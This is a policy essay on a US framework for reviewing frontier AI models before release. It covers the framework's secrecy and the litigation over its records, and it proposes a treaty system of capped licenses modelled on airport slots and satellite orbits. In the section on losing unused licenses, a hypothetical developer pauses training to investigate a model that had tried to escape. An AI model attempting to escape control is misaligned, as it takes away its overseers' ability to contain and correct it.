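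The administration finished its framework for reviewing models by August 1 but did not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Outsiders know its contents mostly from leaks. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a "national-security risk". A source said that neither term had a clear definition. A mix of officials, rather than a single agency, would review each model. The framework exempts open models, as *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports. The exemption spares their developers a delay, but some of them worry that customers will prefer models the government has reviewed.

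The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for the documents on September 1, as Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, explains. On October 30 the government replied that all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt from disclosure. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index:

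- The framework itself, which is seven pages long.
- A draft executive order from May 24, which the government cites as its record on legal authority.
- 28 messages, nearly all emails, telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a model before its release.

### Reasons for secrecy and demands for rules

The government argues that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists. A White House official also told Axios that the government does not have to broadcast a document just because it is unclassified. Some of this is fair, since developers could game a published hacking test and attackers would learn from a list of partners where to find an unreleased model. Knowing which law the government relied on seems much less useful to attackers.

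In September, more than 25 groups, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish the framework's standards, requirements and structure. In their letter (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), they accept that some parts may have to stay secret but warn that rules known only to the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), smaller and open-source developers mostly missed the preview. The companies that attended could plan their next models around rules that their rivals could only guess.

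A company can decline the review, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that this could leave gaps in coverage. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that decline may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts.

Other critics want a way to challenge decisions. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, argues that the order relies on broad discretion and tries to bypass the courts. The Center for American Progress concedes that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, but worries about what the same power would allow next, such as secretly giving one party's national committee a new model before an election and denying it to the other. It wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure,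 court review and perhaps a congressional override. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also asked for a process set by law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

American law has a model for quick review. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled that a state could require approval of films only if the censor went to court promptly and carried the burden of proof. It is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any system for licensing them should include free-speech protections anyway. A treaty could adopt the procedure without the constitutional argument. Inspectors could suspend a license at once and give written reasons, and the suspension would end after 14 days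 unless an independent panel confirmed it. Both American restrictions lasted about 14 days, so a faster review would have been realistic.

Secret rules would do more damage in an international regime. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the American framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A state giving up its own developer in exchange for access would need to know the answer before signing.

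### Leaving disputes to the presidents

When the United States and China disagree about how to apply the published rules, someone has to decide. Plan A, the proposal to let dozens of companies reach the frontier together under a common ceiling, mostly leaves that decision to the two presidents. In its scenario for 2031, a Chinese company comes close to building AI that keeps learning on the job. American regulators want a ban, but Chinese regulators see no problem. The presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. In the scenario, nations generally ban a practice when a majority of them, weighted by "bargaining clout", consider it unsafe.

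*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, objects that the plan does not narrow what the parties can fight over, as an agreement should. Under Plan A, each country could cripple the other's data centers but would lose its own as a result. The critique argues that neither would accept that exposure without knowing how they would settle smaller disputes. Radar can detect a nuclear launch, but the warning sign here might be disagreement among a panel of experts. The critique also doubts that the plan lacks a tiebreaker by accident, since any that suited Washington would probably be unacceptable to Beijing.

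One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. The author argued that even a loose arrangement, in which countries can see each other's research and handle problems case by case, would be a big improvement on the present. The critic answered that the two countries would not agree to the plan without more structure.

Both have a point. The critique's example of a good procedure is dispute settlement at the World Trade Organization, but the United States blocked new appointments to its appeals body, which stopped hearing cases in December 2019. A written procedure does not bind a great power that no longer wants to follow it. Still, the two presidents can put off a dispute about a training method, whereas a cap requires a decision every time a license becomes free. If the presidents had to settle each one, companies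 would spend their time lobbying the White House and the Chinese leadership. The treaty could send disputes to the technical commission first and set a default in case the two sides stay deadlocked. The safest default is to leave the license unissued and the disputed practice banned.

### Length, renewal and changes of ownership

A developer planning to spend $50 billion on a cluster would want a long license, but compute requirements fall so quickly that five years would be a very long wait for an applicant that just missed out. The three-year limit suggested earlier for existing developers would be a reasonable compromise for every licensee, since the chips go out of date in a few years anyway.

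The licenses should expire at different times. Under a cap of five, two could expire in the first year, two in the second and one in the third, with each new license lasting three years. A newcomer would then wait at most a year for the next opening, and the licensees would not all rush to finish one last model at once.

License renewal can easily become automatic. Since 1996, American law has barred the FCC from considering rival applicants when a broadcaster asks to renew its license. An AI licensee with a good record doesn't need this protection, because three years of clean inspections should earn it a high score in an open competition.

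Licensees should not be able to sell their licenses. Airlines get takeoff and landing slots at London's Heathrow airport for free but can trade them, and Oman Air reportedly paid $75 million for one daily pair of slots in 2016. The treaty should also state that a license is not property, so that creditors can't claim it in a bankruptcy, as in effect happened with NextWave's radio licenses.

If two licensees merge, the new company should give one license back. European regulators imposed a similar condition in 2012, when they required British Airways' parent company to release 14 daily pairs of Heathrow slots as part of its purchase of the airline bmi. But a merger rule would not cover every takeover. Microsoft, for example, hired Inflection's founders and most of its staff without buying the company. A license should therefore lapse if the holder loses most of its researchers or control of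 its chips, even if its shareholders stay the same.

### Losing an unused license

At busy airports in Europe and many other places, an airline that uses a series of slots at least 80% of the time can keep it for the next season. An airline with a weekly slot in a 30-week summer, for example, has to use it at least 24 times. This prevents airlines from hoarding slots, but it also gives them a reason to fly when they have few passengers. The EU suspended the rule during the pandemic, then brought it back with a 50% threshold. Lufthansa said it would still have to operate 18,000 unnecessary flights in the winter of 2021–22 to protect its slots. Ryanair replied that Lufthansa could sell the seats cheaply.

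It would be dangerous to revoke an AI developer's license for using less than 80% of its permitted training compute in a year. A developer that stopped training for three months to investigate a model that had tried to escape could use at most 75%, so it would lose its license. To avoid this, it might keep training or run pointless training jobs to reach 80%.

Satellite rules are a better model. An operator normally has seven years after filing with the ITU to put its satellite into service. Since 2019, a company with a large constellation must also launch 10% of its satellites within two years after that deadline, half within five and all within seven. An AI licensee could have 12 months to raise its money, secure its site and admit inspectors. After that, it could train as little as it liked, and pausing for safety would not count against it. A company that stopped all frontier work for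 two years could hand back its license and keep the right to apply again.

### Keeping places for newcomers

European law gives newcomers first claim on half of the airport slots that airlines have returned or never held. Airlines seldom return slots at the busiest airports, so few reach newcomers there. If airlines gave back 2% of an airport's slots each year, newcomers would have first claim on 1%. Newcomers that do get slots may not last. Virgin Atlantic used most of the slots released in the bmi merger for a new domestic airline, which closed after two and a half years.

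The ITU uses two systems for satellites in geostationary orbit, a ring about 36,000 kilometers above the equator where a satellite stays over the same spot. In most frequency bands, whoever files first has priority, and later operators must avoid interfering. This favored countries that already had satellites, and in 1976 eight equatorial states claimed to own the parts of the orbit above them. Other countries rejected the claim. But in 1988 the ITU's members completed a plan that reserved at least one position for every member state in certain bands.

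Both systems waste some of the orbit. Filing was cheap, so Tonga claimed 16 positions in the late 1980s, far more than it could use. After other operators objected, it kept a handful and rented them out. Many of the positions in the 1988 plan have never held a satellite, because the countries that own them can't afford or don't need one.

First come, first served would be the worse system for AI because it would reward rushing. A cap of five licenses makes it impossible to reserve a place for each state, but the treaty could reserve one license for a developer that has never held one and has no licensee among its owners. If no suitable developer applied within a year, the license should remain unissued. If it went to an established company instead, such companies might try to discourage newcomers from applying.

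### A checklist for a proper allocation

The table lists questions about any award of scarce rights, with answers for the American releases of 2026 and for airport slots in the EU. The questions about reasons and appeals matter most, because without adequate reasons and a way to appeal, a losing applicant has little chance of proving that anything else went wrong.

| Question | American model releases, 2026 | EU airport slots |
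|---|---|---|
| Did the awarding body publish its criteria before anyone applied? | No | Yes |
| Does a law clearly give it the power to refuse? | Disputed | Yes |
| Could every qualified applicant take part? | Unclear; many smaller developers missed the briefings | Yes |
| Is the body independent of the applicants and their rivals? | Unknown | Yes, by law |
| Did it give the losers specific reasons? | Not in its first letter to Anthropic | Yes |
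| Can they appeal to someone who did not make the decision? | No published procedure | Yes |
| Can outsiders see who received what? | No | Mostly |
| Do the rights expire, so that others can compete for them? | Unknown | No, if the airline keeps using them |
| Is there a real opening for newcomers? | Unknown | Small at the busiest airports |
| Can a holder pause for safety without losing its place? | Unknown | Only in exceptional cases |
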